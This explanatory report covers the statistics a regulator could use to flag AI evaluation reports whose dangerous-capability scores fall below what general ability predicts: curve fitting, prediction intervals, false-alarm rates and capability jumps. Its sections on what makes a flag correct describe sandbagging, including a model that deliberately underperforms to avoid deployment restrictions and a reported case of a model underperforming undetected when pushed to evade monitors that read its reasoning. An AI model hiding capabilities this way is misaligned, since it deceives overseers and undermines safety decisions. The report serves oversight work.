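# False alarms and misses when regulators flag AI evaluation reports for unexpectedly low dangerous-capability scores

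## What it means to flag a low dangerous-capability score

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them, usually before release, for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. The result is a dangerous-capability score, most often the percentage of tasks the model completed. Developers publish these scores in documents called system cards or model reports, and use them to decide which safeguards a model needs. A regulator usually can't repeat the test, but it can estimate what a model of that general ability should score and flag the report if the published score is far lower.

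### What developers report, and why a score can be too low

A low score can help a developer conclude that a model is safe enough to release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry account of this kind of testing, includes a method based on comparison alone. If a new model scores consistently lower on biology tests than an older model the developer has already judged safe enough to release, the developer can treat the new one as acceptable too. An understated score could therefore lead a developer to accept a model that needed further examination.

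How much a reader can check depends on what the developer reports. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) reviewed the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro using a checklist of details an outsider would want to know: how many questions the test had, how graders marked the answers, which safeguards were active, how uncertain the result was, and how human experts did. These reports were among the most detailed of spring 2025, but none gave full details of elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing time and repeated attempts that testers use to bring out what a model can do. A reader who suspects that a score is too low needs those details most.

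A low score can have an innocent cause as well as a deliberate one. Testers may have allowed the model one attempt at a task when it would have succeeded given ten. Safety training may have made the model refuse questions it could have answered. Sometimes the test is set up incorrectly. For example, OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, then revised the model's figures on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, on 22 September to correct a misconfigured evaluation. A similar error in a cyberattack test could leave a misleading score in public for weeks.

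The question format can also hide a gain in capability. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on a version of a virology test with one correct option per question, the same as its older model o1. SecureBio, which makes the test, later ran both models on a harder version that asks for every correct option, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier version may have reached their ceiling. If so, no comparison of scores on that version would have revealed the gain.

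Rerunning the test would settle most doubts, but the questions may be private, like the 33-question bioweapons test in the Claude Opus 4 report, and outsiders may have no access to the model without its safeguards. They can still use public evidence of the model's other capabilities. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks from leaderboards, published charts and system cards into one index, and found Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI was looking for a model that was surprisingly strong for its release date, whereas a regulator would flag one that seems surprisingly weak for its general ability.

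### The flag in four steps

The regulator begins by estimating a general capability index, one number for the model's overall ability, from many ordinary benchmarks. One such index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI computes from 41 benchmarks on a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Developers also use these indices. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview uses an in-house version of Epoch's. The index must leave out the dangerous-capability test under scrutiny, because an understated score on that test would lower the index and therefore the predicted score, making the shortfall look smaller.

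Next comes the link between the index and the test. The regulator takes earlier models whose scores on the same test are public (the calibration set) and fits a curve through them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the form of the curve, with scores running from 0 to 1:

score = σ(α × (C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α is the test's slope, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve. When capability is far below the test's difficulty, the score is near zero and extra capability barely raises it. The score climbs quickly around the difficulty level, passing 50% where C equals D, then flattens as it nears 100%. Differences in difficulty explain gaps like GPT-5 mini's in Epoch AI's data, where the model, at its medium setting and with a capability index of about 142, scored 78% on one maths test and 19% on a harder one. The slope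 determines how sharply a test separates models. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, so going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

A straight line through raw scores would fail at both ends, since it would eventually predict scores below zero or above 100%. One remedy is to stretch the scores before fitting. Rearranging the formula gives

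ln(score / (1 − score)) = α × (C − D)

which is a straight line in C, so ordinary regression can find α and D. The stretching has a cost. The logarithm has no value at exactly 0 or 100%, and dangerous-capability tests do produce zeros: Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3 Pro both scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, a test of complete, multi-stage attacks. An analyst has to nudge such scores inward, and the size of the nudge matters. A zero moved to 0.1% becomes −6.9 on the stretched scale; moved to 1%, it becomes −4.6. With a small calibration set, one hopeless model can tilt the whole line.

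Epoch AI instead trims scores to between 0.1% and 99.9%, then fits them on their original scale, assuming less random variation near the ends. For an expected score of μ, it assumes a standard deviation of 2s√(μ(1 − μ)), where s is the standard deviation at an expected score of 50%. If s is 10 percentage points, the standard deviation at an expected score of 95% is only about 4.4 points. A 10-point shortfall would then be unremarkable at an expected score of 50%, but very unusual at 95%, where it is about 2.3 standard deviations.

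The third step is to read the new model's predicted score off the curve. For example, on an invented cyber test with a slope of 0.10 and a difficulty of 145, a model with an index of 155 should score σ(0.10 × 10), or about 73%.

Last, the regulator subtracts the predicted score from the reported one. If the developer reported 55%, the residual is −18 points, a shortfall of 18. With a flag line at 15 points, the regulator flags the report. A reported 60% would have passed. The right flag line depends mostly on how widely sound scores scatter around the curve, which is hard to learn from a handful of models.

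The procedure only makes sense if general ability predicts scores on particular tests, and on public benchmarks it does so fairly well. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) compared predicted with actual scores in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind Epoch's index. The average R² (the share of variation that the predictions account for) was 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. They had fitted the curve to these same scores, so a new model's scores should be harder to predict. They also say that a single number can't capture everything a model is good at.

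Scores must also count success the same way to be comparable. Most figures in Epoch's cyber collection are success rates on a single attempt, but OpenAI's hacking challenges count a success in any of 12 attempts, and Anthropic's smart-contract test counts one in any of eight. A single-attempt score compared with a curve fitted to 12-attempt scores will show a shortfall caused by the scoring method rather than the model.

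### Counting right and wrong flags

Every score is either sound or materially understated, and the regulator either flags it or doesn't.

| | Sound score | Understated score |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | False alarm | Correct flag |
| Not flagged | Correct pass | Miss |

The false-alarm rate is the share of sound scores that the regulator flags. The miss rate is the share of understated scores that the regulator fails to flag. It has to be stated for a particular size of understatement, because a 30-point understatement is far easier to catch than a 10-point one. The base rate is the share of all scores that are understated, and precision is the share of flagged scores that are understated.

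A low false-alarm rate does not guarantee high precision, which is the share of flagged scores that are understated. Suppose a regulator checks 210 scores, of which 10 are understated, with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 40%. It would expect to flag 10 of the 200 other scores and 6 of the 10 understated ones, so 6 of its 16 flags would be correct.

| | Sound | Understated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
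| Flagged | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Not flagged | 190 | 4 | 194 |
| Total | 200 | 10 | 210 |

Only 6 of the 16 flags are right, a precision of 38%. The 5% false-alarm rate is the share of sound scores that are flagged, not the share of flags that are wrong. Precision is low because sound scores are so much more common than understated ones that 5% of them comes to 10 false alarms, more than the 6 correct flags. If 100 scores were understated alongside the same 200 sound ones, the same flagging rule would produce 60 correct flags and 10 false alarms, and precision would rise to 86%. These base rates are invented, and the true one is poorly known.

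### What makes a flag correct

A flag is a false alarm if an independent team with full access to the model would find that the score was right because the model really is weak in that field. Claude Opus 5 looks like such a case. *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi's commentary on the model's system card, describes the model as strong on many practical tasks but weaker on cyberattack and biological threats, in part because Anthropic avoided the relevant training. A prediction based on the model's general ability would be too high, so flagging an accurate cyber score would be a false alarm.

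The team might instead find under-elicitation, which is honest testing that didn't bring out what the model can do and which leaves fairly concrete signs. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, gave a paper a failing mark for elicitation if it tested the model at default effort when a better set-up existed for that model family. It also failed papers that didn't report whether a reasoning model had its reasoning switched on, or whether a model able to use tools had any. A regulator could look for the same omissions in a developer's report.

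The remaining possibility is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes the relevant case, in which a model hides a dangerous capability to avoid restrictions on its deployment. A developer could also train a model to fail such tests. Anthropic distinguishes sandbagging from low scores caused by safety training or an unclear question. The distinction is sound but hard to apply from outside, especially for a regulator who has only a percentage score. OpenAI found that when testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, it could underperform on purpose without detection, even though the monitors read its written reasoning.

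It is therefore better to count a flag as correct whenever strong elicitation would have given a materially higher score than the one reported, whether the cause was deliberate or not. The harm from an unnoticed capability doesn't depend on why the test missed it, and the residual gives no information about intent.

Whether a flag is a false alarm can depend on whether it is meant to detect deliberate underperformance or any understated score. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team built models that underperformed on purpose, and another tried to distinguish them from ordinary ones. In the first phase, the detecting team misclassified all but one of the five models. Further training on a single correct demonstration reliably restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes raised the ordinary models' scores too, which the paper counts as a source of false positives.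 That is right if the goal is to detect deception. But a regulator who wants to know what a model can do would be correct to flag an ordinary model whose score jumps under better elicitation, because its original score understated its capability.

Two words in the definition need defining in advance. "Material" needs a number, perhaps ten points, or whatever gap would change the safeguards a model requires. "Strong" needs a budget, because someone can nearly always raise the score a little by using more computing time. A sensible standard is the effort a capable and well-funded misuser could manage. Even then, the true score is unknown until someone makes that effort. As *Propensities Please* (2026) points out about sandbagging, underperformance is relative to a capability that may itself be unknown.

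A developer that openly discloses light elicitation is a hard case for the definition. Suppose its report states that the model got one attempt per task, no tools and little compute, because time was short. The reported score is 40%, and a thorough test would have given 60%. The developer hasn't misled anyone, but a flag is still correct because the score is 20 points too low. That seems right, since an attacker won't keep to the developer's limits. Disclosure should still affect the next step, because the regulator can ask for a fuller test straight away instead of first asking for an explanation. The definition doesn't distinguish developers that disclose light elicitation from those that conceal it, which is a good reason for a regulator not to publish flags as accusations.

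Light testing is harder to detect when every developer does it. The curve is based on scores that earlier developers reported, so it predicts what developers usually report for a model of that ability, which might be lower than what strong elicitation would produce. If they all test lightly, the curve is low too, and no shortfall appears.

As of 6 December 2026, nobody appears to have published false-alarm or miss rates for this exact flag, which is raised when a developer's reported score falls below the one predicted from general ability. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) report the closest figures in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They looked for odd patterns in models' answers to individual questions on a test of refusing harmful requests. They set their cutoff to flag 10% of genuine models, which they call a policy choice. At that cutoff, they caught 90% of runs in which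 a prompt told the model to change its behaviour only in its weakest category of question, but just 35% of runs in which it changed its behaviour throughout. A second check, which compared each model with its own past results, caught 84% of the runs with changes throughout. A regulator with a single total for a new model has neither the individual answers nor the past results that these checks need. Ho and colleagues also measured false positives, which averaged 38% on simulated data, but their detector was designed to find sudden speed-ups in AI progress. Neither set of rates applies to a reported total, so estimates for this flag have to start from how far sound scores differ from their predictions.

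## How wide the prediction interval is with few models

The lower half of a prediction interval is how far a sound score could plausibly fall below its prediction. Its width depends on how much models of the same general ability differ on the test, and on how well the regulator knows the curve. Five or eight earlier models are too few to estimate the curve well.

### Where the width comes from

The arithmetic is easiest for a straight line. Suppose the calibration set contains n models, and model i has a general capability index of xᵢ and a score of yᵢ, related by

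yᵢ = a + b × xᵢ + eᵢ

Here a and b are the true intercept and slope, and eᵢ is the amount by which model i departs from the line, with standard deviation σ. The fitted line passes through the point (x̄, ȳ), where x̄ is the models' mean index and ȳ is their mean score.

The score of a new model with index x can differ from its prediction because scores scatter around the line, just as earlier models' scores did. This scatter has variance σ² and would remain even if the regulator knew the line perfectly. The line's height is also uncertain because it is estimated from the average of n scores, which adds σ²/n to the variance.

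The slope causes more trouble. Its estimate has a variance of σ²/Sxx, where Sxx is the sum of the squared distances between the earlier models' indices and their mean. An error in the slope tilts the line around the average model. It does no harm there, but the harm grows with distance, adding σ²(x − x̄)²/Sxx. The errors are uncorrelated, so the variances simply add up:

variance of the miss = σ² × (1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Sxx)

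The regulator doesn't know σ and has to estimate it from the residuals. The estimate, s, is the square root of the sum of squared residuals divided by n − 2. With few models it is a poor estimate. If five models give an s of 8 points, the 95% confidence interval for σ runs from about 4.5 to 30 points. With 20 models it runs from about 6 to 12. Student's t distribution allows for this by replacing the usual bell-curve multiplier with a larger one. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, counting only scores that fall too low, the multiplier is 1.645 if the regulator knows σ, 1.73 with 20 models and 2.35 with five. The flag line is then

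flag line = t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Sxx)

The distance term matters a lot because capability rises over time. The model a regulator most wants to check is often the most capable one yet, so its index is higher than that of any model in the calibration set. If the earlier indices are evenly spaced and the new model is one step further on, its index is about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean with five earlier models and 1.8 with 20. Rounding to two standard deviations makes the distance term 4/(n − 1).

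### Flag lines for an invented test

Take the invented cyber test from the previous section, and suppose that the residual standard deviation is 8 points and the new model's index is two standard deviations above the calibration mean. Both numbers are made up. The formula gives these flag lines, in points below the prediction:

| Earlier models | t at 5% | Square-root term | Flag line, 5% false alarms | Flag line, 1% false alarms |
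|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.35 | 1.48 | 27.9 | 53.9 |
| 8 | 1.94 | 1.30 | 20.2 | 32.7 |
| 20 | 1.73 | 1.12 | 15.6 | 22.9 |
| 34 | 1.69 | 1.07 | 14.5 | 21.0 |
| Unlimited | 1.645 | 1.00 | 13.2 | 18.6 |

In the earlier example, the developer reported 55% against a prediction of 73%, a shortfall of 18 points. With five or eight earlier models, that shortfall is within the normal range. With 20 earlier models, the regulator would flag it at the 5% rate but not at the 1% rate. With five models and a 1% rate, the regulator could not flag even a reported score of 20%.

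Going from five models to 20 lowers the 5% line by 12 points, but adding unlimited models after that would lower it by only another 2.4. The remaining scatter between models can't be removed with more data, only with a better predictor or a cleaner test.

Ignoring these corrections raises the false-alarm rate. A regulator who multiplied 8 by 1.645 and set the line at 13.2 points would expect a rate of 5%. The actual rate would be about 8% with 20 earlier models, about 13% with eight, and about 17% with five.

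The table uses a straight line. For the S-shaped curve, the same formula works on the stretched scale, but the distance between the prediction and the flag line then depends on the predicted score. If the 20-model example is converted to that scale at a prediction of 73%, the flag line is 18 points below the prediction. The same distance on the stretched scale puts the flag line 19 points below a prediction of 50%, but only 5 points below a prediction of 95%.

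AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, counted more than 30 frontier systems in two years of research. If it had run one test on all of them, it would be near the bottom of the table. Individual tests have results for fewer models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, and AISI plotted that result beside those of only a handful of other models. For a test that is new or that developers have recently changed, the rows for five and eight models are the realistic ones.

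### Errors measured on public benchmarks

A residual standard deviation of 8 points may be too high or too low. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, measured how well a model's known scores predict its missing ones. They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, as of May 2026. Only 2,604 of the 11,172 possible scores (23.3%) were available.

Two numbers per model accounted for most of the pattern in benchmark scores. The first is general ability, and scores on all 133 benchmarks rise with it. The second separates kinds of work, with coding and long documents towards one end and competition maths and web search towards the other. In smaller tables with no missing scores, the two together explained more than 90% of the variation. The first alone explained between 78% and 90%, which is encouraging for a regulator who plans to use a single index.

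Their predictor, BenchPress, puts percentage scores on the stretched scale and standardises each benchmark. It then predicts each score by adding an overall level, an offset for the model, an offset for the benchmark and a correction based on the two factors. To test it, Zeng and Papailiopoulos repeatedly hid some of each model's scores and predicted them from all the remaining scores, making about 20,000 predictions. The median error was 4.6 points, compared with about 10 for guessing each benchmark's average. In August they repeated the test on a larger grid of 129 models and 253 benchmarks, and the median error was 4.4 points.

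They also tried an older method that is closer to what a regulator would do. It summarises each model using a fixed set of standard benchmarks, then fits a separate regression for each score it predicts. With the eight best-covered benchmarks as the fixed set, the median error was 5.9 points, so 4.6 points is probably a little optimistic for a flag that uses one general index.

#### Newly released models

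A regulator has to predict the scores of a newly released model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos simulated this for 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and GPT-5.1 in November. For each one, they used only models released earlier, between 23 and 59 of them. They revealed one, five or ten of the new model's scores and predicted the others. The median error fell from 9.2 points with one revealed score to 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

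The last figure makes the predictions look more accurate than they are, because it counts the revealed scores as predictions with zero error. Grok 3 Beta had 21 public scores, so with ten revealed, ten of its 21 errors were zero and the median, 0.5 points, was the smallest of the other 11. The median is more informative for models with many public scores, because ten zeros lower it less. With ten scores revealed, the median error was 5.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had 79 public scores, and 4.2 for GPT-5, which had 67.

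The test also leaves out the hardest cases, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos excluded the newest models in their data. They note that BenchPress isn't designed to predict a much stronger model's scores from weaker models alone. Dangerous-capability scores matter most for models that jump well ahead of their predecessors. In a separate experiment, predictions for recent models were worse when the training data contained only the oldest third of models than when it contained only the middle third.

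### A small median error can go with a wide interval

Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that an interval had to be 27.0 points wide from end to end to contain the true score 90% of the time. A median error of 4.6 points therefore doesn't by itself support a flag line at 10. The middle column below shows how wide the intervals would be if errors followed a bell curve with the same median error.

| Share of scores inside | Width under a bell curve | Measured width |
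|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17.6 | 19.6 |
| 90% | 22.6 | 27.0 |
| 95% | 26.9 | 35.4 |

If errors are symmetrical, 5% of sound scores fall below the lower end of a 90% interval. The interval is 27.0 points wide, so a flag line about 13.5 points below the predicted score would give a 5% false-alarm rate. The invented example, with 34 models, put the line at 14.5 points, so its residual standard deviation of 8 looks reasonable for ordinary benchmarks.

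The gap between the two columns grows as the intervals widen, which is a sign of heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are more common than in a bell curve. The median error of 4.6 points doesn't show this, because it would be the same whether the largest error were 15 points or 50.

Prediction errors tend to have heavy tails when some scores are far easier to predict than others. In this data, the typical error was about 40 times larger for the hardest model to predict than for the easiest. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only the 20% of predictions they had most reason to trust, the median error dropped to 1.8 points. Predictions were better for benchmarks that had scores from many models and correlated closely with another benchmark. A private biology test with eight public scores has data from few models, and it may not correlate closely with another benchmark either.

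Heavy tails matter most when the regulator wants false alarms to be very rare. As an invented example, suppose 90% of sound scores have errors with a standard deviation of 6 points, and the other 10% have errors with a standard deviation of 20. The median error is then 4.4 points, close to the measured one. A regulator who assumed a bell curve with that median error and wanted 1% false alarms would set the line about 15 points below the prediction, but would actually flag 2.7% of sound scores. Getting down to 1% would require a line almost 26 points below. For 5% false alarms, the line would only have to move from 10.7 points to 11.8.

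### Calibrating the line without assuming a bell curve

Zeng and Papailiopoulos produced their intervals by conformal calibration, which uses the size of past errors directly instead of assuming a shape for their distribution. In the simplest version, the regulator fits the curve on some models, predicts the scores of others held out of the fit, and sorts the errors, starting with the largest shortfall. If a new model is like the held-out models, its error is equally likely to fall in any position in that order. With 19 errors there are 20 possible positions, so a sound new score has a one in 20 chance of a larger shortfall than all 19. A flag line at the largest past shortfall therefore gives a false-alarm rate of 5%.

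This reasoning works whatever the distribution of the errors, but with m errors, the lowest false-alarm rate a regulator can promise is 1/(m + 1). That is 11% with eight errors and just under 5% with 20, and a rate of 1% requires 99 errors. The limit is higher if the regulator has to split a small set of models between fitting and calibration. With 20 models split evenly, it is 9%. Leaving out one model at a time uses more of the data but gives a weaker guarantee.

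Despite this limit, the regression formula gives a 1% line of 32.7 points with only eight models, because it assumes a bell curve far out in the tail. Eight models provide no evidence for or against that assumption so far out.

The obvious remedy is to pool errors from many tests, as Zeng and Papailiopoulos did. They first estimated how risky each prediction was from the disagreement between several predictors and the amount of supporting data. They then divided each error by its estimated risk, found the 90th percentile of the results, and multiplied it by the risk of each new prediction, so uncertain predictions got wider intervals. With thousands of errors, even the 95th percentile is easy to estimate. A regulator could use errors from ordinary benchmarks to estimate the tails in the same way, provided dangerous-capability scores scatter similarly. However, errors from the same model tend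 to be related, so 2,604 scores from 84 models contain less information than 2,604 independent ones.

The same study shows how quickly scores on a new test become predictable. For each of 23 benchmarks with at least 30 scores, it set aside ten scores to check the predictions and revealed between five and 20 of the rest, while leaving all other benchmarks visible.

| Known scores on the benchmark | Median error | Width of 80% interval |
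|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8 | 32.3 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| 15 | 4.9 | 23.3 |
| 20 | 4.7 | 23.0 |

At every step, almost exactly 80% of the scores fell inside the interval. Adding models narrowed the interval by 9 points, or 29%, but improved the median error by barely a point, so most of the benefit was in avoiding large errors. Most of the narrowing came from the first ten scores. The regression formula gives a fall in width of 24% for a model of average capability and about 38% for one two standard deviations above average, so it seems to describe real benchmarks tolerably well.

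Conformal calibration's guarantee fails if the new model isn't like the earlier ones. A record-breaking model isn't a random draw from the same population, and sorting past errors can't correct for that. Newer predictors don't yet solve this problem either. Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, describe a network that gives a full probability distribution for every missing score, which is what regulators need to set a flag. They tested its average predictions on benchmark scores, among other data, but left checking the distributions to future work.

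### Noise from short tests

Some of the scatter comes from the limited number of tasks in each test rather than from differences between models. A score from N tasks, on which the model's true success rate is p, has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N), so halving the error takes four times as many tasks. With 40 tasks and a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 7.9 points, which would be enough to account for the entire residual standard deviation in the invented example. Dangerous-capability tests are often this short. For example, the 33-question bioweapons test in the Claude Opus 4 report would have a standard error of 8.7 points at a success rate of 50%.

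This formula treats each task as a separate coin toss, which overstates how much a score would change if someone ran the test again. A model that always solves 20 of the tasks and never solves the other 20 will score 50% every time. But when predicting a score from general ability, which tasks happen to suit that model is still partly luck. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite earlier work in which scores varied by 1 to 3 points between runs with identical prompts, and by more than 5 points between different testing software.

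If every model took the same test in the same way, the residuals already include this noise, and the regulator shouldn't add it again. The regulator should add it when the earlier scores are averages of many attempts and the new one is not. Suppose the earlier scores are precise but still scatter by 8 points, and the new score has 7.9 points of noise. With 20 earlier models, the 5% flag line then moves from 15.6 points to about 21.

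Long, complex tests give the noisiest results because testers can make only a few attempts. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview completed one such test, The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. That result is consistent with a true success rate between 7% and 65%, so a developer who reported one success in ten for the same model could have been honest.

### How closely biology and cyber scores follow general ability

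The width of the interval depends most on how closely test scores correlate with general ability. If the correlation is r, the standard deviation of the residuals is the standard deviation of the scores multiplied by √(1 − r²). This factor shrinks slowly as r rises, and even a correlation of 0.90 leaves 44% of the original spread. If models' scores on a test have a standard deviation of 20 points, the residuals then have a standard deviation of about 9.

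Epoch AI compared its index with individual ordinary benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.90, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96. Rank correlation compares the order of models, not the size of the gaps between them. These values are somewhat inflated because each benchmark also contributes to the index. The wide range of release dates inflates them further, because almost any test will rank a 2019 model below a 2025 one, but a regulator needs to distinguish models released a few months apart.

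*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) directly measures how general capability correlates with hazardous knowledge. It builds a capability score from 14 ordinary benchmarks, including maths, science and reading tests, and compares it with results on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks. The comparison covers 24 base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, and 22 chat models. The rank correlations are below, with signs reversed so that a positive number means more capable models score higher on WMDP.

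| Test | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| WMDP chemistry | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| WMDP cyber | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| CyberSecEval 2, exploitation | 0.31 | 0.49 |

Knowledge of dangerous subjects follows general ability about as closely as ordinary benchmarks do. The exploitation tasks in CyberSecEval 2, a suite of cybersecurity tests, had only a loose connection to general ability (last row). If we treat rank correlations as ordinary ones, which is only roughly right, and again assume a spread of 20 points, a correlation of 0.87 leaves a residual standard deviation of about 10 points and a correlation of 0.49 leaves 17. With a correlation of 0.49 and 20 earlier models, the 5% flag line would be 34 points below the prediction, and the general index would hardly help.

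These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the link between general ability and skill at practical attacks may well have strengthened since. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks cyberattack skill increasingly comes as a by-product of general progress in autonomy and programming. If so, general ability should predict it better than it used to. But the one cyber benchmark that Zeng and Papailiopoulos include, CyberGym, lies near one end of their second factor, beside competition maths, so a single general index would miss part of what determines its score.

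To set a flag line, a regulator also needs prediction errors in score points, not correlations. These errors should be for models left out of the fit, on the practical biology and cyber tests that developers report. The earlier scores should come from equally thorough testing, or differences in testing effort will appear as scatter between models. Ideally someone would publish the errors separately for each developer, since developers specialise. AISI is well placed to do this because it has tested many companies' models itself.

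### When capability jumps

All these intervals assume the new model continues the pattern of the earlier ones. The distance term covers uncertainty about the slope of the line, but not the possibility that the line bends just beyond the last known model.

The trend in cyber test results has bent several times. AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, then in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. After a year, the task lengths predicted by the two rates differ by a factor of about two. The next leading models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, landed well above both trend lines. AISI calls such measures "inexact predictors of performance".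 Both lines plot task length against time, so faster growth in general ability could explain part of the surprise, and a curve based on general ability might have predicted the results better.

It would still have worked poorly on the next generation of models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for cyber risks, compares OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its successor, GPT-6 Astra, on finding and exploiting weaknesses in real systems.

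| FrontierCyber challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |

The older model scored nearly the same at each difficulty level, and slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, which suggests either noise or labels that don't match how difficult the challenges are for models. The newer model gained 49 points on easy challenges, 15 on medium and 22 on hard. For the S-shaped curve to fit all three gains, its slope for easy challenges would have to be more than two and a half times its slope for medium ones. The slopes could differ that much, but nobody could have measured them from earlier models, which all scored close to the bottom.

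AISI's newest test, Zero Energy, is the extreme case. It is a simulated company network that has been through a security design review and has no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests of three OpenAI models on it with their cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed (an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth) and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. Sampling noise doesn't explain this change. Even with only 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate is very likely above 75%.

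If a regulator had fitted a curve to Zero Energy scores before GPT-6 Astra arrived, with a calibration set of models that had all scored zero, the curve would have been flat, the residuals would have been zero, and the formula would have given a very narrow interval around a prediction of 0%. If OpenAI had then reported 0% for GPT-6 Astra, the regulator would have found no shortfall to flag, even though the true score was close to 100%. Less extreme cases are common. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models still score near the bottom of the curve. Overestimating difficulty makes the predicted scores too low, so a regulator is less likely to notice when a developer understates a score.

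After the jump, the data contain zeros and near-perfect scores with nothing in between, so the curve must rise between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, but it could do so anywhere in that range. A sound evaluation of a later model with an index between theirs might give a score of 0% or 100%. A prediction interval that reflected this uncertainty would cover the whole scale, and a regulator who instead trusted the fitted curve could flag a sound report as wrong by nearly 100 points.

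Jumps like this can come from gradual improvement in the underlying skill. If an attack has 30 steps and a single failure ends it, a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time will complete the attack about 4% of the time. At 99% per step, it will complete it about 74% of the time. Pass-or-fail scores on long tasks are therefore hard to predict, though these numbers are only illustrative because real models can recover from some mistakes.

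Counting completed steps gives a smoother measure than scoring each attempt as pass or fail. On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished, while Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished three times in ten. Every model before Mythos Preview scored zero on the pass-or-fail measure, but their step counts differed, so a regulator could have fitted a curve to the step counts before any model completed the attack.

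## Shortfalls that reflect what a developer specialises in

The interval formula treats each model's departure from the curve as independent of the others. But a developer carries over training data, methods and commercial priorities from one release to the next, so if one of its models is weaker at biology than its general ability suggests, the next one probably will be too. A flag line that gives a 5% false-alarm rate across the industry can therefore give one firm a much higher rate and another a rate near zero, and the regulator will keep flagging the first firm for accurate reports.

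### Developer differences on ordinary benchmarks

Ho and colleagues' single-number predictions for SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software problems, were too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which tests work with images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the two developers optimise for different things.

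Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* searches for such patterns across many benchmarks using principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible. The analysis covered benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. It used each model's best score across reasoning settings and filled in missing scores using the five most similar models.

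The first component accounted for about half the variation and had a positive weight for every benchmark, so it looks like general ability. The second had positive weights for tests of operating a computer and doing office work, and negative weights for video understanding and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced maths problems. The five models that scored highest on this second component were all Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all OpenAI's.

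Epoch AI compared the components with those from random data of the same shape and found the second component only borderline significant. Filling in missing scores from similar models could also exaggerate a cluster, because it makes those models look more alike. The analysis also describes existing scores, which is easier than predicting new ones.

How suspicious a low score should look depends on why scores on different tasks rise together. Epoch AI's post describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on every task, so a developer can only improve everything at once, and an unexpectedly low biology score would be hard to explain innocently. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and scores rise together because customers want models that do everything, so a firm that skipped the biology work would have an honestly low score.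 Epoch AI treats the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, which is worse for a regulator relying on residuals.

A developer's weak spots can also disappear. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models scored above their general index in software engineering across most generations and below it in maths. But the maths gap was within one index point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that by June, Claude Fable 5 led a corrected version of FrontierMath. It scored 88% on the hardest tier, which had counted against Claude models in the earlier analysis.

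### Predicting science scores from coding scores
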